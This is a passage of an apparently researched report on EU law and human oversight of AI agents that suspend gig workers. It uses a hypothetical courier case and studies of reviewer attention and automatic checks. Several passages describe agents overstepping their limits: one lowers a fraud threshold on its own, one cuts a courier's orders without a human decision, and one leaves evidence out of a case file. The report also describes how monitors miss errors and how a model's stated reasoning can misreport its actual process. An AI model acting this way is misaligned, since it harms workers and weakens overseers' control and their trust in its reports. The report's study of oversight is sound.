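The question about time, which comes from the Dutch guidance, matters because a company can answer the other four well on paper even if its reviewers have only 30 seconds per case. The question about power is the hardest to answer with figures. If reviewers have rejected none of the last 3,000 recommendations, they may be afraid to disagree, or the software may be very good. A company could find out which by having a second team examine a sample of those cases without seeing the recommendations.

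It could also include some cases in which it knows the worker is innocent. If the reviewer approves those suspensions too, the reviewer is not really making the decisions.

### What the human decision rule leaves open

Under Article 10(5), a decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account "shall be taken by a human being". The provision does not define "taken", and courts have had almost no time to interpret it.

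Suppose someone logs in to Daria's account at 23:10 on a Saturday from an unknown phone in another city. The platform will want to lock the account at once, in case a thief is using it, and investigate afterwards. The wording of the rule weighs against an automatic lock, even a short one, because the rule covers restrictions and suspensions without setting a minimum length and has no exception for emergencies.

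A platform's best argument probably rests on the words that follow, which extend the rule to any other decision "of equivalent detriment". It could say these words show that the whole rule is aimed at serious harm, which a ten-minute lock does not cause. But they describe only the decisions that the rule does not name, and it names suspension, so a suspension is covered however long it lasts. The platform could argue instead that an automatic lock is only a holding measure and that the real decision comes when an employee looks at the case. This argument is weak if the employee starts work on Monday and Daria loses her Sunday shifts.

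The Dutch fine against Uber concerned this earlier stage, when software blocks an account before anyone investigates. For example, according to Sterling, a driver could be blocked when the software detected what looked like a detour to inflate the fare. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. The regulators still treated them as significant because, as the CNIL notes, a blocked driver could not work or earn. If Uber wins its appeal because the blocks were too short to have a significant effect, that will help platforms under Article 22, but it will not settle the meaning of Article 10(5), which does not depend on how significant a suspension is.

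Platforms can adapt to a strict reading. A platform with 20,000 couriers can afford to keep someone on duty at night, and software can alert that person within seconds. The employee could then lock Daria's account for 12 hours on limited evidence. Software may lift the lock by itself when the 12 hours are up or when Daria confirms her identity, because the rule requires a human to impose a restriction but does not cover ending one.

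A manager might also try to take all the decisions in advance by signing a policy under which the software suspends every account that scores above 80. This is a human decision, but it is hard to call it a decision about Daria, whom the manager has never heard of. If signing the policy were enough, the rule would prohibit almost nothing, because people choose the thresholds in nearly all fraud software.

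The more common problem will be an employee who confirms what software recommends. If the employee studies the evidence and agrees, the employee has taken the decision, since the directive lets software support it. But a platform could argue that clicking "approve" without reading also satisfies the text, because the employee still performed the act that suspends the account. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, notes in its summary that another part of Article 10 requires staff who monitor automated systems to have competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions. The paragraph on suspensions does not repeat these requirements.

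That argument would make the directive weaker than the GDPR for the very decisions it singles out. Under WP251, the suspension is still solely automated despite the careless click, so Article 22 prohibits it in principle. If the platform could rely on the contract exception, nothing would require anyone to think about Daria's case before she lost her income. Lawmakers who wanted humans to decide on suspensions can hardly have intended this. Courts are therefore likely to require something close to meaningful human involvement under Article 10(5) too, though this would be easier if national laws made the requirement explicit.

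### When the agent writes the case file

Suppose the platform no longer lets the account agent suspend anyone. The agent still gathers the evidence against Daria, but now it writes an eight-page case file and recommends suspension. An employee, Marek, decides whether to suspend her.

Marek's competence is the easiest part to arrange. He has to know the platform's rules and the common sources of error, such as GPS drift. He also has to know how the agent goes wrong, for example by presenting a guess as fact.

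Marek's information is a bigger problem. Uber's software raised a signal, and the employees in Krakow were supposed to find the other facts themselves. The account agent both raises the signal and gathers the other facts. If it leaves out a message in which Daria told the support desk that the customer's entrance was around the back, the file will still look complete, and Marek will have no reason to search for the message. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on human roles in AI systems, ask whether a person could in principle have formed the same judgment by independent means. Marek could if he has access to the messages and raw location data and uses it. If he has only the file, his judgment depends on what the agent included, and he can check little more than whether the file is internally consistent.

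How much time he needs depends on this. If Marek must handle 240 cases in an eight-hour shift, he has two minutes for each, barely enough to read eight pages. He could not also open the original messages or call Daria. One call might settle the matter. The Court of Appeal did not make an interview compulsory, but an interview distinguished plaintiff 3 from the drivers who won. The agent could question Daria by chat and add the transcript to the file. Marek would then have her side, although no person at the company would have spoken to her.

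Marek needs more power than a "reject" button gives him. If the agent's recommendation is presumed correct, and his manager asks him to justify every rejection but no approval, he will learn to approve. Equinet notes that the directive protects staff who evaluate automated systems from adverse treatment. It is less clear whether this protects Marek, who takes individual decisions.

The agent also makes written records less valuable. A page of reasons for each deactivation would have been useful evidence for Uber. But the account agent can produce such a page for Marek to sign, citing all the evidence and stating that he considered Daria's explanation. The page would read the same whether he had spent two seconds or twenty minutes on the case. A better record would show which original documents Marek opened, what he changed in the draft, whether he called Daria, and how often he has disagreed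 with the agent in similar cases.

Marek's approval would probably fail the test that Uber failed if he had only two minutes and the file. It should pass if he had fifteen minutes, checked the original evidence and called Daria, even though the agent did most of the work. Good preparation might also leave him more time for the call.

The platform must also give Marek control over everything the agent can use to cut off a courier's work, including the system that assigns orders. If Marek has a three-day backlog and the agent meanwhile stops offering Daria orders to prevent further losses, it has restricted her account without a human decision. The agent might do this without any instruction to punish her, because sending the orders to someone else is an effective way to reduce losses.

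### Deciding and supervising

Baum and Laux distinguish two roles that people often confuse. A human "in the loop" is a necessary part of the decision, which cannot go ahead until that person acts. With a human "on the loop", the system runs by itself, but the person can stop or change it.

The difference may be a single software setting. In one version, the agent's recommendation to suspend Daria's account waits until Marek approves it. In the other, the suspension takes effect at 18:00 unless he stops it first. He may see the same screen and file in both. But if he is ill that day, Daria keeps working in the first version and is suspended in the second. The second version almost certainly breaches Article 10(5), because the suspension can happen without any human act. Baum and Laux treat a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", so even a careless click in the first version would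 count as being in the loop.

They also argue that a person outside the decision can protect people better than one inside it. Someone who must approve every case before work can continue becomes part of the routine, has a stake in keeping it moving, and tends to trust the software. They define a supervisor as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They find this idea in Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively, whereas under the wording of Article 22 it matters only whether a decision was solely automated. Good supervision under Article 14 may therefore protect people more than formal approval under Article 22.

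Suppose the account agent recommends 1,000 suspensions a week, and Marek and his colleagues approve 990 of them after a quick look. A supervisor picks 50 cases and spends an hour on each. She finds that 12 come from streets where GPS is unreliable, and she stops the agent from using location data there. That helps hundreds of couriers whose cases she never read. Marek and his colleagues, who approved cases one by one, had missed the pattern because each saw only a few of the affected cases.

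But the supervisor acted too late for many of the couriers already suspended. On Baum and Laux's account of timing, someone who reads logs afterwards can change future decisions but cannot prevent the ones in the logs. A supervisor can prevent a suspension only if she sees it before it takes effect, and she will not see the 950 cases outside her sample. Only a required human decision ensures that no courier loses an account before a person has acted. The drawback for the platform is that real fraud may continue while a case waits. The platform can shorten that wait by hiring more reviewers, whereas a courier has no way to make a supervisor act sooner.

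The comparison also favours supervision because it compares supervision done well with approval done badly. Supervisors can be inattentive too. Baum and Laux acknowledge that watching a system that nearly always runs without help may be harder than taking part in it, because the person has less practice and less reason to concentrate. Their criticism of Article 22 applies to its wording more than to its use in practice, since WP251 and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal both required more than a human presence. Article 14 also does not entitle Daria to have anyone look at her case before she is out of work.

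The Platform Work Directive requires both that a human take each decision to suspend and that qualified staff monitor and evaluate the systems behind those decisions. Baum and Laux recommend a similar division, in which people at different levels of an organisation check individual decisions, overall patterns and compliance with the law. Different people need to do these jobs. If Marek approves suspensions in the morning and evaluates the agent's accuracy in the afternoon, he is partly evaluating his own work.

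Supervision matters more for the operations agent, which may carry out hundreds of steps an hour. The human decision rule does not apply to paying invoices or editing code, and a company that required approval for every step would lose most of the benefit of using an agent. Baum and Laux suggest that people may have to control fast-moving agents largely by setting limits before they start and revising them based on how the agents behave. The company could require approval before the agent pays more than €5,000 or edits any setting that affects couriers' accounts. The second limit would have stopped the agent from lowering the fraud threshold on its own.

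## How well human reviewers catch errors, and how much they can review

Marek can protect Daria only if he notices when the software is wrong about her. EU lawmakers relied on reviewers to notice such errors when they required a human decision, but even a competent reviewer with real authority can miss them. Researchers have tested how often recruiters, bankers and programmers miss software errors.

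In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", including that once a machine does the routine work, the person supervising it loses the practice needed to step in when it fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises later studies in which people watched reliable machines less closely and accepted recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny is called automation bias, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers remain aware of it. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it comes from software.

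### Recruiters and lenders

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues looked for both mistakes. They ran their experiment in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the researchers were then staff of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

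First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two versions of a recommendation system. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version ignored both. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one of the versions, and earned more if the chosen applicants had performed well.

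The researchers told the professionals which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The warned group followed the generic version as often as their colleagues followed the fair one. Professionals without software favoured women, those with the fair version favoured neither sex, and those with the generic version favoured men. The generic version also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair version did not reduce bias by nationality.

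The professionals often overrode the software, however. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the software partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred. Their overrides did little to correct its errors, and its bias still affected their choices.

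The experiment paid the professionals for picking good performers, not for treating applicants fairly, so some may have accepted the discrimination knowingly. Choosing between two short profiles also differs from deciding whether Daria stole a meal, because Marek can look for further evidence. But the experiment does count against two common remedies, which are warning reviewers and showing them how much each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade. The professionals had both, and the outcome was still discriminatory.

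In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Marek lacks such feedback too. If he suspends an innocent courier who never complains, he will probably count the case as a success.

### Checking an agent's finished work

Programming suits this kind of research because testers can establish whether code works. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that an automatic check detected in two others, and contained an error that the check missed in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

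Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Asking Marek whether he is sure would therefore give a platform little information about whether he has missed an error.

Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference to how many they fixed, which suggests that Marek needs to know about deliveries and GPS more than he needs practice with the agent. Participants spent longer on the tasks in which they found the error, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

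After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had really performed, the kind of feedback the recruiters and bankers had asked for. The share of hidden errors participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though some of the improvement may have come from practice.

An obvious failure also made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed the automatic check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but if the effect is real, a reviewer who sees twenty sound recommendations between two bad ones may miss the second bad one.

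Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether better presentation helps reviewers catch errors. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. The standard screen showed every step the agent had taken, with screenshots. The new screen added a list of what the task required, the assumptions the agent had made, and links to the evidence for each.

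The employees judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the standard screen and 37 with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen, and that the small gain came from no longer rejecting correct ones. They worked faster with the new screen, taking 230 seconds instead of 271 to identify a wrong answer. But when they missed a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new screen, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Twelve employees are too few to rule out a real improvement in accuracy.

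The new screen put a green tick next to each requirement the agent had classed as met, even if the agent was wrong. In an earlier round with other designs, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. Similarly, if Marek's eight-page case file is well organised and each step sounds sensible, he may become surer of the recommendation without judging it any better.

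*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. It is hard to know whether this makes reviewers look better or worse than they would be at work. Marek may know the streets where the couriers work, an advantage laboratory participants lack. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let participants use a browser, so many redid the task themselves, which several said they would not bother to do in everyday life.

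### Approving actions one at a time

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, so they need to supervise it while it works. One way is to have the agent ask for approval before it acts. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, did this by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing the requests with an automatic check for users on several subscription plans. Its users have therefore produced a lot of data on how people respond to such requests.

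Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Users may be rubber-stamping, but the rate could also be this high because most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 approves 97%, but so does one who rejects 30 at random and stops about one dangerous action. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

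Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them. Some of those plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted, so this figure does not measure how well people spot danger. It does suggest that they read plans more closely than single commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring attention. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

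Developers working on their own code may be more careful than the testers, who had no project of their own to protect. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more attentive. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing human approval with its own product, so it would be good for another group to repeat the experiment. The decline over a long session fits what Bainbridge and her successors would have expected.

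People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

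Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching for problems. That is plausible, but people don't always interrupt because they have caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted to take the next step themselves.

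These programmers also have a reason to be careful that Marek lacks, because they have to repair any code the agent breaks. If the agent wrongly recommends suspending Daria and Marek agrees, she bears the loss.

### The hours that review takes

Even an attentive reviewer has limited time. The figures in this table are invented and assume that each reviewer works eight hours a day without a break.

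| What people review | Number | Time for each | Hours needed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every suspension | 400 a month | 15 minutes | 100 a month | Less than one full-time |
| Every action by the agents | 2 million a day | 30 seconds | About 16,700 a day | About 2,080 |
| 0.1% of the agents' actions | 2,000 a day | 15 minutes | 500 a day | About 63 |

A platform that considers suspending 400 couriers a month would need only two or three people to review every case, even at an hour per case, so cost is a weak argument against the rule that a human must make these decisions.

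Reviewing every action of the operations agent or others like it, however, would take a workforce larger than many of the companies that use agents. The agent's two million actions a day include steps as small as opening a file or comparing two numbers on an invoice. Thirty seconds per action is optimistic, since employees in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment needed nearly four minutes to judge one answer and still missed almost half of the wrong ones. At four minutes per action, the company would need about 16,700 reviewers.

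The company could limit review to actions that it cannot undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a large sample from its customers' agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This estimate is approximate because an AI model classified each action without its context. If the same share applied here, 16,000 actions a day would need review, which would occupy 500 people at 15 minutes per action.

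That would still leave out some harmful actions. When the operations agent lowered the fraud threshold from 80 to 70, anyone could have changed it back in seconds, but the couriers the software had suspended in the meantime would still have lost their shifts.

### How many errors get through

A simple formula gives the number of errors that pass without correction:

N × p × (1 − s × d)

- N is the number of actions.
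- p is the share of actions that are wrong.
- s is the share of wrong actions that reach a reviewer.
- d is the share of those that the reviewer catches.

Suppose the agents take 2 million actions a day and 0.1% of them, or 2,000, are wrong. Half of the errors reach a reviewer, so s is 0.5, and reviewers catch 60% of those, so d is 0.6. Reviewers therefore stop 600 errors. The other 1,400 get through, including 1,000 that never reached a reviewer and 400 that reviewers missed.

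The value of 0.6 is invented too, and the experiments give lower ones.

| Experiment | What people had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Wrong answers from a web-browsing agent | 13 of 24 (54%), with either screen |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden errors in an agent's code | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among routine requests | 143 of 1,053 (14%) |

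The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people did worst where errors were rarest and the work was most repetitive. Routine approval of an agent's actions would also be repetitive, and errors would be rare. About 1,610 of the 2,000 errors would pass with d at 39%, and about 1,860 with d at 14%.

Better reviewers can solve only part of the problem. Even if they caught every error they saw, the other 1,000 each day would still get through because nobody reviewed them. Sending half of all errors to a reviewer is also hard. The 63 reviewers in the earlier example see 2,000 of the 2 million actions. If the company picked those at random, they would include about two errors. To include 1,000, it would need a selection method that finds errors at 500 times the rate of random selection.

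The formula treats d as fixed, but Anthropic's testers became less attentive as the requests added up, so giving each reviewer more to check would probably lower d. It also counts a delayed payment of €11 as much as a lost account, and it leaves out cases in which reviewers overturn a correct decision, as the recruiters and bankers often did.

For suspensions, the human decision rule fixes s at 1, so the result depends on what share of errors the reviewers catch. Suppose the account agent recommends 400 suspensions in a month and 40 are wrong. If Marek and his colleagues catch 60% of the wrong ones, they spare 24 couriers and wrongly suspend 16. If they catch 40%, they wrongly suspend 24.

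More time might help here. Doubling the review to 30 minutes would take only another 100 hours a month. If that raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, eight more innocent couriers would keep their accounts. Nobody knows yet whether it would, because none of these experiments involved suspensions. A platform could find out by testing both review lengths on old cases whose outcome it knows.

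### When AI helps the reviewer

Another AI system could review all 2 million actions when people cannot. In the experiment, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did as well late in a session as at the start. If a check this good examined every action in the example above, about 220 of the 2,000 errors would pass instead of 1,400. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, and that were comparable in severity to deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, an AI model graded the sessions, and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

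An earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was less favourable. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Dangerous commands are also easier to recognise than a false accusation of fraud, which may look just like a true one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

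False alarms would also create work. The check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. At that rate, 2 million actions a day would produce about 8,000 false alarms. If a person spent 15 minutes on each, the company would need 250 reviewers to handle them. Claude Code avoids most of this work by having the blocked agent look for a safer way to continue. It goes back to asking a person for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

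The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve an action. Daria's platform could similarly give a second AI model her messages and the original location data, but not the account agent's case file. The model could then alert Marek that Daria had told the support desk about the back entrance, a fact the file left out.

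Whether the decision is still Marek's depends on how he uses the second model. If he follows up the message himself, the model has made him a better reviewer. But if the model only produces the same recommendation, and Marek approves because the two match, the result depends on software at every stage. That match does not weaken the argument from SCHUFA that the recommendation is the real decision.

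Baum and Laux use two medical examples to distinguish independent judgment from seeing a case through a machine. In breast cancer screening, an AI system marks suspicious areas, and the radiologist examines the image and the patient's history and forms a separate judgment. A surgeon who operates with a digital overlay of the organs beneath the skin sees the patient partly through the machine, and could not form the same judgment without it. The radiologist and the surgeon may both be indispensable to the outcome, so requiring Marek's approval does not make his judgment independent.

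The platform has more freedom when the second model's output favours the courier. If the model rates the evidence as too weak and the case is closed automatically, Daria keeps working, and neither Article 22 nor the human decision rule prevents this. Marek would also have fewer cases and more time for each. But he may come to trust the remaining cases, assuming the software has already removed the mistakes.

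The platform can test for this by giving Marek cases that the second model wrongly let through. In Anthropic's data, the automatic check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and human testers stopped six of those, or about 5%. Adding the human to the check would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. If Marek did no better, his approval would add almost nothing to the software's check, and it would be hard to call his involvement meaningful. The AEPD lists automation bias among the threats that come with agents, and separately warns against shifting all responsibility to the human supervisor. A platform that kept Marek in place after such a result would be shifting responsibility in this way, because his name would be on decisions he had almost no chance of correcting.

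## Explaining a decision

Daria knows things about her case that Marek doesn't know and the software has no data on, such as which entrance the customer uses. She could point out an error that Marek missed, but only if the platform tells her what it suspects and why. The stock message about "irregular activity" is too vague for her to answer.

### Four duties

EU law entitles her to four kinds of information, three under the directive and one under the GDPR.

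| Duty | When | What Daria receives |
|---|---|---|
| General information (directive, Article 9) | By her first working day, before changes that affect her work, and whenever she asks | The kinds of data and decisions involved, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspension |
| Explanation (directive, Article 11(1)) | Without undue delay | An oral or written explanation of one decision, and a contact person to discuss it with |
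| Written reasons (directive, Article 11(1)) | By the day a serious decision takes effect | A written statement, even if she has not asked for one |
| Access (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | Normally within a month of her request | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision |

The European Union requires platforms to provide the general information in writing and in plain language. Daria gets a short version covering the systems that directly affect her, and she can ask for a detailed one covering all relevant systems. Workers' representatives get the detailed version before the platform starts using a system. Daria could have known from her first day that complaints, GPS gaps and failed selfies count towards a suspension, and that complaints count most. But she can't learn from this information what went wrong on a particular Friday.

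Daria needs an explanation of the decision itself. The platform must name a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons with her. Recital 49 specifies that this person must be human, so an AI agent may draft the explanation, but the platform can't offer her only a chatbot to discuss it with.

If the employee on night duty locks Daria's account at 23:10 on a Saturday, the platform has until midnight, only 50 minutes later, to send her written reasons. The directive does not list what the statement must contain. Courts have said more about the right to "meaningful information" under the GDPR, and their judgments are the best guide available, although the GDPR is a different law.

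### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic to her. The agency cited trade secrecy and told her little except that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 a federal court held that this was not enough. The ruling was final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had already met its obligation, so CK had to go to court again.

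The administrative court in Vienna then noticed that, according to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, even though the actual profile had cost her the contract. The court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also asked for a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule during the surrounding year.

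The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The ruling settled an old dispute. Metikoš recounts that some scholars had argued that the article required only general information about a system, which a company could give before making any decision.

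The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and clearly enough for the person to understand which data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement. A company cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. They added that the agency had to explain any difference between her actual profile and the favourable one it had sent her.

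This standard favours an explanation that CK can understand over one that she can verify. She has a separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct. But without the formula or other people's scores, she has to trust the agency's account of how it used her data.

Trade secrets and other people's data can limit the explanation, but the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Under the directive, courts in platform work disputes can similarly order a platform to disclose confidential evidence, and can take measures to protect it.

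CK won a final judgment in 2019. She waited more than five years for an authoritative statement of what the agency owed her, and her case then went back to Vienna for the court there to apply it.

### What Uber and Ola had to tell their drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with similar questions on 4 April 2023, the day it ruled on Uber's deactivations. In one case, six drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated their average ratings. In another, three drivers asked Ola, a ride-hailing company with an Indian parent, about its "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" of each driver and how it allocated rides.

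Uber's matching system groups nearby drivers and passengers into a batch and looks for the best pairs. According to van Helden, Uber said that the system considered location, direction of travel, traffic, geographical factors and the expected time to reach the passenger, among other things. A single match or fare makes little difference to a driver's income. This was a problem for the drivers because the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions covered by Article 22, which must have significant effects.

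The court solved it by considering the fares together. In a passage that Worker Info Exchange quotes, the court called them "successive decisions, each with financial consequences" that determine what drivers can earn. Ines, the cleaner whose search rankings fell, could use the same argument, since she also lost her income one booking at a time. But courts outside the Netherlands need not follow the ruling.

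Worker Info Exchange reports that the court ordered the companies to disclose the internal profiles and performance tags they kept on drivers. Metikoš reports that an explanation should include the factors in the decision and their weighting "at an aggregate level", and be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons. The companies objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court said that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because they could protect their secrets by explaining the algorithms in part.

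The drivers had also asked for their data in a form that other software could read. WageIndicator notes that a PDF did not meet this standard. The directive now gives workers the right to take their ratings and reviews elsewhere as well, so Daria could have the platform send hers directly to a competitor.

Metikoš criticises the Dutch court for limiting the right to an explanation to Article 22 decisions. Article 15(1)(h) requires meaningful information "at least in those cases", which could also cover other automated decisions, and in 2020 the Austrian authority granted a request about a decision that was not solely automated. The CJEU's judgment in CK's case concerns only Article 22 decisions, so it did not settle whether the right extends to others. If the Dutch court is right, the better Marek reviews decisions, the weaker Daria's right to an explanation under the GDPR becomes. She could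 still rely on the directive, but a warehouse employee could not. Article 86 of the AI Act, which lawmakers finished after Metikoš wrote, now reduces this gap. It lets people ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, even if a person made the decision using the system's output.

In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court penalised Uber for failing to explain two drivers' deactivations, even though the drivers had already won the right to an explanation in court. ADCU reports that the penalty was €4,000 a day with no upper limit and had reached €584,000. Uber had disclosed nothing about the profiling, factors or logic behind the decisions. It argued that more detail would endanger its security and trade secrets. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that Uber also said "very specific circumstances" had caused the software to flag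 the accounts. The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. But Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the court considered the explanation for a third driver sufficient, so Uber was evidently able to meet the standard.

The dispute over fares and matching has continued in a collective claim against Uber. In the claim's summary, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a Dutch foundation alleges that drivers still do not know which data Uber uses, what it concludes from them, or how this affects their pay and rides. Economists working for the foundation estimated that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch sample had come to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. This is one side's provisional estimate, and the claim is undecided. The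 economists used ride data that the foundation had obtained through access requests, and combining many drivers' data in this way can reveal a pattern that an explanation of a single fare would not.

### A statement of reasons for Daria

Suppose the points table flags Daria and Marek decides to suspend her. He could write this:

> Dear Daria,
>
> At 18:40 today, Friday 4 December, I suspended your account until noon on Tuesday. I suspect that you marked orders as delivered without delivering them.
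>
> Our fraud software flags every account that scores above 80, and yours scored 87. All accounts start at 20. Two customers reported missing meals this week, on Tuesday and Thursday, which added 30 points. Your phone showed you 200 metres from the customer's door when you marked today's 13:15 order as delivered, which added 25. Today's selfie did not match your photo, which added 12. Without any one of these three, the software would not have flagged you.
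>
> I read both complaints and looked at the map and the selfie. The selfie is too dark to judge, so I ignored it. I suspended you because of the complaints and the distance. I called you at 18:20 but could not reach you. I have not checked whether GPS works well in that street.
>
> If you can explain any of this, please call Petra on the number below. She has the full file and can lift the suspension. You can also ask us to review the decision, and we will answer in writing within two weeks.
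>
> Marek

The letter covers what the courts asked for, including the data, their weights and what would have changed the result. It also separates the software's reasons from Marek's, which matters because they differ. Daria can reply that the street has tall buildings, and point out that the software would not have flagged her without the selfie that Marek ignored.

The law probably doesn't require Marek to list what he failed to check, but the sentence that does so may be the most useful one for Daria. The platform might object to printing the points and the limit, since a thief could then try to stay at 79. It could instead write that the complaints counted most, then the distance, then the selfie. That should satisfy the Amsterdam court, which asked only for weights at an aggregate level. The letter gives the dates of the complaints but not the customers' names, because Daria doesn't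 need them to respond.

The sentence on what would have changed the result needs care. Removing just one factor, whether the complaints, the GPS distance or the selfie, would have brought Daria below 80. If the platform mentioned only the selfie, that would be true, but she might buy a better lamp and be flagged again the following week because of the distance.

### Logs, stated reasoning and causes

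This letter was easy to write because the score is a sum. If the account agent had recommended the suspension instead, Marek would have two records to work from. One is the action log, a list of what the agent did and the results it got. At 14:02 it opened a complaint, at 14:03 it opened the location record, and at 14:06 it held back €11. Software outside the language model can write this list, so the model can't leave anything out. The other record is the reasoning that the model writes while it works or when someone later asks about the decision.

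The log and the agent's stated reasoning may both omit the cause of the recommendation. Suppose Daria made several spelling mistakes in her message to the support desk, and the agent recommends suspension more often for couriers who make such mistakes. The log shows that the agent opened her message, but it would show the same for a courier with perfect spelling. The stated reasoning mentions only the GPS gap and the complaints. An engineer would have to rerun the case with the spelling corrected to find the cause.

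Asking the model why it acted does not solve this, because its answer is newly written text and may not describe what happened inside it. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

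### How often the stated reasoning leaves out the cause

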